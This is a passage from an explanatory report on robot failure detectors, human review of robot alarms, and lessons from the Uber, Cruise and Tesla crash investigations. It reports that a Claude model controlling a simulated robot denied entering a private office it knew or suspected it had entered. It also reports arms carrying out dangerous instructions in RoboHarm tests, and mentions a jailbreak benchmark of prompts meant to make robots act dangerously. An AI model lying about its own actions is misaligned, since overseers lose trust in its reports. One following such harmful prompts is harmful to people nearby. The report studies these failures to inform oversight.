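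The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unseen ones, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

### Learning from successes alone

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains failure detectors using only successful runs, which is useful because few companies would let a robot break glasses just to collect training data. Its most consistent method trains a network to turn camera images and joint positions from those runs into numbers that look like random noise around zero. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce numbers further from zero, so the method uses the squared distance from zero as its failure score.

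The tests used small models trained for one task each, not VLAs. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. These figures appear to use whichever score worked best in each test, which an operator could not know in advance.

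Xu and colleagues also changed the conditions, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula next to it. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most methods got worse on the real robot, and some marked nearly every run as a failure. Xu and colleagues point out that successful runs in these conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Separate thresholds for each condition helped, but setting them requires successful runs in that condition.

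### When does a failure begin?

Park and colleagues object to how SAFE uses its labels. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, compares a failed run with a successful one and applies the penalty

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

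where m is the desired gap. With m = 1 and highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. Only the peaks count, so the good grasp can keep a low score. Another penalty finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. Nobody has to mark when the failure began.

For the evaluation, GPT-5.2 marked the start of each failure in the videos. These are the results on unseen LIBERO tasks, with SAFE represented by the version that adds up its scores:

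| Model | SAFE: balanced accuracy | SAFE: average alarm | Hide-and-Seek: balanced accuracy | Hide-and-Seek: average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77.5% | 27.2% of the run too late | 83.4% | 1.9% of the run early |
| π0 | 80.1% | 5.2% of the run too late | 89.2% | 5.2% of the run early |

In a 20-second task with OpenVLA, SAFE's alarm would come on average more than five seconds after the failure began, while Hide-and-Seek's would come 0.4 seconds before it. These figures cover only the failures that the detectors caught, and are averaged over permitted false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25 per cent, which are high for a working robot.

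On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek scored 91.4 and 97.2 per cent on unseen tasks from two sets, while SAFE scored 79.7 and 87.8 per cent. Hide-and-Seek's advantage was smaller on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, where it scored 71.3 per cent on unseen tasks and a simple measure of distance between activations scored 70.4 per cent.

An earlier alarm is not always more informative. In one test by Gu and colleagues, SAFE flagged 40 per cent of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector may have been responding to a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake in progress. An operator could use such an alarm to decide whether to start the task, but an investigator would learn little from it about what went wrong later.

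In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked the start of each failure by hand. They recorded 500 LIBERO runs for each of three VLAs, then trained their detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others. Because labelling every frame is slow, the detector first learns from automatic hints, such as inconsistencies between successive action chunks or unusually large movements. People then label only the 15 per cent of training runs about which the detector is least certain.

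The table shows each detector's AUROC for separating normal from failing moments on the unseen tasks. For SAFE and FailureSpot, it gives the better of two versions. STAC-Single is a fixed formula that compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks and needs no training.

| Model | STAC-Single | SAFE | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.642 | 0.766 | 0.905 |
| π0-FAST | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.858 |
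| OpenVLA | not applicable | 0.677 | 0.665 |

FailureSpot's advantage is large for π0, small for π0-FAST and absent for OpenVLA. At the threshold with the highest accuracy, its average alarm came before the average start of failure. But Ma and colleagues compared averages, which can hide late alarms in individual runs. An operator would also need labels for the new tasks to identify that threshold.

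### Clutter, new objects and reworded instructions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under conditions that differed from its calibration runs. On a real Franka arm, they introduced new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. They also trained and calibrated a version of SAFE, called SAFECAST, on additional runs with distracting objects or reworded instructions.

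They measured F1, which balances the share of failures caught against the share of alarms that are correct. These are averages over permitted false-alarm rates from 10 to 90 per cent:

| Test | Alarm in every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

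On the real arm with π0, raising an alarm in every run achieved a higher F1 score than either SAFE or SAFECAST. Constant alarms score well here because about 58 per cent of the runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that were correctly left alone. Even so, the comparison suggests that both detectors missed many failures. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, which is closer to what an operator would choose, SAFE's F1 was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30.

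The detector generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues added variations such as lighting and table texture to the training data than when the data varied only in distracting objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change. They did not test slow connections or missing image tokens, which would also make new runs differ from the calibration runs.

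### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs and fails in 20. A detector catches 80 per cent of failures and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of successful runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Successful runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or 25 per cent, are correct. If the robot failed in 200 of the 1,000 runs, the same detector would raise 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 80 per cent would be correct. So as the robot improves, a larger share of the detector's alarms will be false, even if the detector stays equally good.

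Researchers usually test monitors on robots that fail far more often than a working robot should. In Gu and colleagues' tests on the real arm, half of the runs failed. They write that a score above a threshold set for a false-alarm rate α indicates failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". With α at 5 per cent, an alarm in the example above is 25 per cent likely to be correct, not 95 per cent as a reader could take the phrase to mean.

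For half of the alarms in that example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 per cent while the monitor still detected the same share of failures. Reaching that rate would require at least 61 successful runs in the second calibration group. A warehouse could collect them in a day, but it might need a new set for each robot, model version and type of task.

### Should the detector run in the cloud or on the robot?

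None of these studies compared running the detector on the device, at the edge and in the cloud, so what follows is inference. Computing power probably won't determine where the detector should run, because Hide-and-Seek took only one millisecond per step on a workstation card. Park and colleagues compared it with a vision-language model that watched the video for signs of failure. That model took 2.3 seconds per step and was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 84.3 per cent for Hide-and-Seek.

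Where a detector runs is more likely to depend on which activations it reads. SAFE uses the last layer before the action. In π0, this layer is part of the action head, so if the head runs on the robot, the detector can run there too. In OpenVLA, it is the last layer of the backbone, which may be in the cloud. A detector running in the cloud with the backbone can also read its other layers, including activations that are never sent over the network.

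But an alarm from the cloud may reach the robot too late. In the glass example, the robot sent the first frame showing the glass in its new place at 300 milliseconds, and each reply took about 300 milliseconds. A cloud detector's alarm would have arrived at about 600 milliseconds, 200 milliseconds after the collision. The robot itself had an image of the moved glass at 200 milliseconds, which left up to 200 milliseconds for an onboard detector to compute a score and for the arm to stop. Even then, a detector like SAFE might not have raised an alarm, because it is trained on whether the robot completed its task, not on whether it broke a glass on the way.

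If the connection fails, an alarm from the cloud never reaches the robot, and the robot cannot distinguish this from a run without problems. The cloud could send a regular "no alarm" message with the number of the frame it checked, and the robot could slow down when these messages stop.

If a detector on the robot reads only the action head and the robot's own image features, it can miss errors in how the backbone processed the instruction. It could also read the features that arrive from the cloud, but these may be out of date. If a small onboard model takes over, the robot needs a version of the detector trained on that model's activations. Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two versions of π0 because the two versions had different activations.

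A company could run two detectors, one in each place, and stop the robot when either raises an alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the combined rate can be as high as 10 per cent. Setting each to 2.5 per cent keeps the combined rate at or below 5 per cent, however much their false alarms overlap, but each detector will then miss more failures.

### Stops that need no learned score

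A robot can also stop according to fixed rules, such as when the force at its wrist exceeds a limit or a person comes too close. These rules need no failed runs for training and work without a connection. They also make stops easy to explain afterwards, because "wrist force above 20 newtons at 410 milliseconds" identifies the cause, while a trained monitor's "score 0.47, threshold 0.44" does not.

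Rules also miss some failures. A force limit would have stopped the arm only after it touched the glass. A 200-millisecond limit on feature age would have kept the arm from using the old feature, but replies took 300 milliseconds, so the limit would have blocked all the other cloud features too. Neither limit would detect the robot putting the wrong medicine in a drawer.

Rules that detect failure from the robot's motion work for some models and not others. Ma and colleagues found that OpenVLA often froze when it failed, π0 kept repeating unsuccessful grasps, and π0-FAST swung its arm too much. A rule that raises an alarm when the arm has been still for several seconds would suit OpenVLA but miss many of π0-FAST's failures. STAC-Single, which uses a fixed formula, nearly matched FailureSpot on π0-FAST in simulation but did much worse on π0. On Gu and colleagues' real arm, STAC-Single's AUROC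 on unseen tasks was 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

It therefore makes sense to let fixed rules on the robot stop the arm immediately and to use the learned score for milder responses, such as slowing down or requesting a new chunk, where a false alarm does little harm. Park and colleagues tested one such response in simulation, having π0 generate several candidate chunks at each step and executing the one with the lowest failure score. This raised π0's success rate from 83.4 to 87.4 per cent.

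## When can human review change what the robot does?

An alarm helps a person only if there is still time to act on it. In the glass example, the arm hit the glass 220 milliseconds after it started moving, too soon for anyone to press a button. But someone could have decided beforehand that the arm must move slowly while people are at the table, or read the log afterwards and changed the rules for the next day.

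| Kind of review | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | An operator allows the arm to clear a table with glasses on it | Whether the robot starts, and within what limits |
| Intervention | An operator stops the arm or steers it by remote control | The rest of the task |
| Later examination | An engineer studies the log and video of the collision | Future tasks, through new rules or retraining |

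### Seconds and milliseconds

A π0 chunk of 50 movements lasts one second. If a person took five seconds to check and approve each chunk, a 20-second task would take two minutes, and the robot would stand still for most of it. The scene could also change during those five seconds, so the person might approve movements based on an outdated image.

Five seconds is optimistic for someone who was doing something else. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency, but a remote operator also has to work out which robot needs help and what it was doing.

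The last chance to intervene is also hard to identify. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025) had five people watch short generated videos of accidents and mark the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. They kept only the videos on which the answers largely agreed, with a standard deviation below one second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A system that waits for the last moment before calling a person will therefore often call too late.

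So human approval has to apply to whole tasks, to risky steps, or to alarms after which the robot has already stopped.

### Which steps need approval?

*LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer with three automated gates, which check the task, each action and each irreversible operation. A person could not keep up with the checks on each action but could take part in the other two. For example, they could approve a cleaning job and then separately approve pouring out a chemical.

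A company should not rely on the model alone to recognise such steps. In the RoboHarm tests, the company Robocurve gave each of three models five dangerous instructions, 20 times each, on real robot arms. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the other 80, which included putting a compressed-air can on a burner. GPT-6 Astra refused on safety grounds twice in 100 trials. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* points out that the third model, MolmoAct2, cannot refuse in words. A fixed rule could require a supervisor's approval before any can goes on a burner. This rule would not depend on the model's judgement of danger, although some software would still have to recognise the can.

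If an operator approves a path while the glass is left of the plate, that approval should also expire when the glass moves. A system could do this with Li's numbered scene revisions, by tying each approval to the revision the operator saw. Cancelling approvals after every tiny change would again require operators to approve constantly, so the rule might cover only new objects or hands near the planned path.

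### Asking when more than one plan remains

Besides following fixed rules, a robot can ask for help when it is uncertain. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) illustrates KnowNo, an influential early method, with the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four candidate plans, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability.

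KnowNo keeps every option that the model scores above a threshold. It sets the threshold from 400 scenarios with known answers, using conformal prediction, the method also used for failure detectors. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.10 to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl and that option had scored 0.92, it would be the only one left and the robot would carry it out.

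The operator chooses how often the right plan may be missing from the remaining set. Ren and colleagues tested a kitchen robot with a target of 85 per cent. The robot asked for help in 67 per cent of trials and got a correct plan in 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent without help. With a simpler way of choosing the set, it had to ask for help in 81 per cent of trials to get equally good plans.

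However, the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, but the arm sometimes failed. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly. If they got one answer in ten wrong, the share of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

In a longer task, sorting toy food according to a person's preferences, the robot asked for help at least once in 92 per cent of trials. Asking this often would overwhelm anyone looking after many robots, but the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary work should produce fewer questions. A weaker model asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5 as the planner, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, but the help rate rose to 86 per cent. If a robot loses its cloud planner and switches to a smaller one on board, its operators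 may therefore get more questions just when the connection is poor.

### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

KnowNo can ask which bowl to use but can't tell whether the arm is able to pick it up. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, present a method that covers both, called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot generates ten candidate action sequences. A network trained to predict future camera images estimates the outcome of each, one Gemini model describes the outcomes in words, and another compares the descriptions with the instruction. The options include "none of the above", and conformal prediction again determines which options remain:

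| Remaining options | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One action sequence | Executes it |
| More than one option | Asks a question in words |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to correct the movement by remote control |

The method has to avoid false certainty when all ten candidates do the same thing. Suppose a user asks for a block to go in the hole "on my dominant-hand side", and every candidate uses the right-hand hole. The software first has the model list possible meanings and their probabilities, say 0.7 for a right-handed user and 0.3 for a left-handed one. It then calculates

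P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning)

The right-hand hole gets 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, and "none of the above" gets 0 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2, both remain and the robot asks. Without this step, the model tends to give nearly all the probability to the right-hand hole.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that put a cup in one of two bins. On ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an earlier system that never asked, which is three of 20 trials. They also measured the share of each run in which a person had to intervene:

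| Who or what triggers the intervention | Cup task | Inserting a block |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-aware steering | 6% | 5% |
| A person who watches constantly | 10% | 6% |
| Disagreement between copies of the model | 16% | 26% |

These figures understate the human effort because Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one control step, while a person needs several seconds to read and answer it. The table also leaves out the time that a person watching constantly spends monitoring the robot between interventions.

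After the interventions, a small extra network learned from the corrections. The robot then needed recalibration because its movements had changed. The tests used a small model trained on 100 demonstrations per task, not a VLA, though the method needs only a model that can generate varied candidates. The method checked the candidates two or three times per task, for example before grasping and before placing. That pace suits human reviewers, but the glass could still move between checks.

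### ASIMOV-Agentic and automatic stops

When a planner in the cloud directs a VLA, the planner is the natural place to decide when to ask. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities that it tests:

- refusing tasks that violate operating limits
- triggering an intervention, such as a protective stop, after a hardware fault or when a person is too close
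- keeping the VLA from tasks that are impossible or too unfamiliar
- asking a person when the instruction or scene is unclear

The third ability matters because a VLA without a way to refuse will output movements for almost any instruction. Google DeepMind refers readers of the ER 2 model card to a separate safety technical report for the results. The meaning of any such score depends on whether the test also penalises unnecessary questions, since a planner that asks about every task never misses a necessary one.

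A related benchmark from November 2026, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains 1,500 prompts designed to make a robot do something dangerous. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, ER 2 scored 73.5 per cent, while a system using the newer Gemini 4 Argon was safe 98.8 per cent of the time. If each prompt counts once, the newer system failed on about 18 prompts.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, both without human review. This saves reviewers' time, but if the planner overlooks a person crouching behind a table, the robot will start moving again. Google DeepMind described a similar function in an earlier model as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, and tells users in ER 2's model card not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. It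 would be safer to leave the stop to a certified sensor and to require a person's approval before the robot restarts after a collision.

### Automation bias and lapses of attention

Even when a robot asks for help in time, the operator may answer poorly. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants were more likely than people without an aid to miss events that the aid failed to report. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them. A robot that asks only when it is uncertain could cause operators to miss problems in the same way, because they may assume that all is well when it doesn't ask.

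Reviewers also become less attentive over time. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) found that people watching a moving pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Someone who watches a warehouse robot all day would also rarely see a failure if it fails in 20 of 1,000 runs. Neither experiment involved robots like these, so they show what type of error to expect but not how often it will occur. A company could measure the error rate by mixing recordings of known failures into its reviewers' work.

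### Sixty-five alarms at three minutes each

The failure detector in the previous section's example raised 65 alarms in 1,000 runs, of which 16 were correct. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alarm, the review takes 3.25 hours, including nearly two and a half hours on false alarms. If the reviewer gets used to false alarms and dismisses four of the 16 correct ones, eight of the 20 failures will go ahead, because the detector misses another four.

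Suppose the 1,000 runs fill an eight-hour shift. The reviewer is then busy 41 per cent of the time. If alarms come at random, 41 per cent of them arrive while the reviewer is dealing with another, and the average wait is about a minute. Giving the same person a second group of robots doubles the workload but raises the average wait to about six and a half minutes. Every robot therefore needs a safe way to wait, which is easy for an arm above an empty table and harder for one holding a full pan.

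Alarms often come in clusters, because one event can affect many robots at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo later acknowledged that a spike in these requests caused a backlog and that slow replies added to the congestion. A cloud failure could cause a similar spike in alarms from a warehouse full of robots, so staffing for the average number of alarms is not enough.

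Waymo's staff answer questions while the car continues to drive itself. With some humanoids, a person controls the movements. 1X, which began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, offers to have its staff control the robot remotely for chores it has not learned. Such a robot's log has to record when the person took over and when the VLA resumed, or an investigator could blame the model for a person's mistake, or the reverse.

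Remote help also depends on the network. UA.News reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. If one connection carries the VLA's movement commands, the operator's video and the operator's stop command, a single fault can block all three. The robot should therefore stop by itself when it loses the connection, and people nearby need a stop button that works without a network.

### Examining runs that seemed to go well

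Reviewers who examine runs later have no such time limit, but a company has to choose which runs they examine. Reviewing only failed runs would miss many unsafe ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests in which robots that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of runs, for instance because the arm hit another object on the way. In the warehouse example, a rate of 18 per cent would mean 180 unsafe runs. Since only 20 runs failed, at least 160 unsafe runs would have counted as successes. A random sample of 50 successful runs would contain about eight of them.

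Reviewers also need evidence other than the model's own account. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) had Claude models control a simulated robot in situations designed to expose failures. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. The robot's position record would show whether it had entered the office.

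Reviewers can make mistakes too, so others should be able to check their verdicts. Robocurve published video and logs of all 300 RoboHarm trials. They show that 25 trials ended because an arm overheated, and that the company counted 22 of these as failed attempts. Leaving out the overheated trials raises the share of attempted tasks that GPT-6 Astra completed only slightly, from 61.9 to 64.5 per cent, but nobody outside the company could have known this without the recordings.

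### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing situation they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

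The log of the glass collision could lead to the same result if a careless reader took the entry "no stop command" to mean that the operator failed to act.

The objection to Elish's pessimism is that a company can design the job so that the operator is in control. The operator needs the authority to stop the robot, enough time to do it and the information to know when. Much of this can be measured. If nearly all operators in a realistic drill stop the arm within four seconds of a visible hazard, it is reasonable to ask why one of them did not react to a hazard that was visible for ten seconds. Authority is harder to measure, because a worker who is allowed to press the stop button but loses pay for every interruption has less authority in practice than the manual describes.

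This reply is convincing for slow hazards, but no display or training would have given the operator time to save the glass. Responsibility for that collision lies with the people who chose the arm's speed, the permitted feature age and the rules for working near a person. Adding an operator to watch the arm would only have added another person to blame, without changing the outcome.

### A record of the review

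Suppose that, on another day, a detector stops the arm on its way to the plate and asks for help. The log could keep the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R12, about decision D31. Reason: failure score above threshold |
| Evidence shown | The image behind the alarm, a live image 0.3 seconds old, the planned path |
| Options | Continue, plan a new path, take control, end the task |
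| Decision | Plan a new path. Reviewer 8 |
| Delay | On screen after 0.4 seconds, opened after 50, answered after 62 |
| Robot's response | Received the answer after 62.2 seconds. Scene unchanged. Started the new path after 62.9 |

The reviewer needs both the old image, which explains the alarm, and the live image, which shows whether the danger still exists. The planned path should appear over the live image, because a description in words would be too imprecise to show whether the arm will miss the glass. To limit automation bias, the screen should not preselect "continue", and the robot should stay stopped if nobody answers.

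The three times under "Delay" separate problems that need different remedies. Here the request waited almost 50 seconds for somebody to open it, and the reviewer then took 12 seconds to decide. More staff would shorten the wait, while a clearer display might shorten the decision time. If the log recorded only the total of 62 seconds, a manager could blame the reviewer for the time the request spent in the queue.

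The last row is necessary because a robot may keep moving after it is ordered to stop. EmbodiedGovBench tests whether robots obey a human override, and a log can show the same thing in daily use if it records the time of the command and the measured motion of the arm. If the arm kept moving for two seconds after a stop command, the reviewer made the right decision and the fault was in the network, the software or the brakes.

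## What have investigators learned from recorded data?

The glass collision is an invented example with an unusually complete log. Real investigators have to work with whatever a company recorded, kept and handed over. Three car crashes show what they can learn from those records. None of the cars ran a VLA. Each used separate programs to detect objects, predict their paths and plan the car's own path, and onboard computers controlled its movements. The cases therefore reveal little about old cloud features or unsynchronized clocks, but a lot about who holds the evidence and what people do with it.

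### Uber: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 kilometres an hour. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

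| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
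| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 22 metres away and needed about 27 to stop at the system's braking limit. The engineers had programmed a one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. During that second, the software held back the brakes and checked the hazard without alerting the safety driver. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not avoid. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The safety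 driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The car was a Volvo, and its standard control units recorded the last seconds separately, so the investigators did not have to rely on Uber's data alone. The two sets of data on the car's motion agreed.

Volvo's automatic braking might have saved Herzberg, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her path. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. These results assume that the sensors work perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good outcome.

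A camera facing the safety driver showed that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her and named this the probable cause. An investigation limited to the vehicle data could have ended with that finding.

Interviews and company records showed that the safety driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance a few months earlier. Uber had switched from two operators per car to one, and it rarely used the camera footage to check for inattentive drivers. The NTSB therefore listed contributing causes that no sensor on the car could have recorded: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to guard against complacency, and Arizona's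 insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Cruise: a video that nobody explained

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her, stopped for a moment, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

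Cruise (2024) published two commissioned reports on the crash in a filing with a California regulator. In the first, the engineering firm Exponent explains why the car moved again. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car. It therefore treated the crash as a side collision, for which it was programmed to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting that position. The car stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others.

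Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a log of error messages would have been little help. The camera footage was more useful because one side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time she was under the car.

The second report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers what Cruise did with this footage. Within minutes the company had a 14-second video, which ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but the system notified nobody until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the car had moved, and posted this in a staff chat at 3:45. More than 100 employees had been told before the company began briefing officials that day.

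In the first briefings for the mayor's office and the state and federal regulators, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video and answer questions, but poor internet connections interrupted the video. Cruise continued to give reporters a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior communications staff knew by then that this was wrong.

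The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, received the full video the same day. But the written report that Cruise filed that afternoon left out the dragging, and so did a second report ten days after the crash. California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). To avoid prosecution, the company agreed to pay $500,000 and meet a set of conditions for three years.

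A company can hand over a complete recording and still fail to give a truthful account. Regulators should not have to find the most important second of a nine-camera video on their own, and a robot's log would be much harder to read than a video.

The two inquiries also differ on intent. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and errors of judgement. But Cruise later accepted a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had already noted that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's (Smith, 2024). Quinn Emanuel also did not interview the regulators.

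Two gaps in Cruise's records made the inquiry harder. The company's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs that showed how far the car had moved. A forensic review could not determine which version of the video the state regulator had been shown. A robot company could avoid the second problem by recording exactly which files it showed to whom, in the same tamper-evident way as it records the robot's movements.

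### Tesla: data that the company could not find

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, at about 100 kilometres an hour. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

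After a crash, a Tesla normally packs its Autopilot data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn the snapshot into a video that shows what the system detected, planned and commanded. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* began asking for this data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers for the identifiers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car never sent the snapshot.

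The police still had the car's computers, which the plaintiffs obtained in 2024. The plaintiffs' experts recovered the snapshot and evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it, while Tesla called its failure to provide the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had marked its own copy for deletion as soon as the upload was complete, which was standard practice. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably also acted to delete the copy on the servers. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla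 had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it.

The recovery of the deleted files nearly failed when Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' specialist, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger a software update that overwrote the files, so he worked from a copy of the memory.

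In the video he made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle from about 52 metres and a pedestrian from about 35, distances it covers in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. The plaintiffs argued that radar data, which Tesla had produced late, would show that the car detected the parked vehicle from more than 107 metres away, nearly four seconds before reaching it. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer used it to argue that the car should have warned the driver that the road was ending. Both could be right, because the data shows what the car detected and planned but not how to divide the blame between driver and manufacturer.

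On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash, and the company was told to pay $243 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). About $200 million of this was punitive damages.

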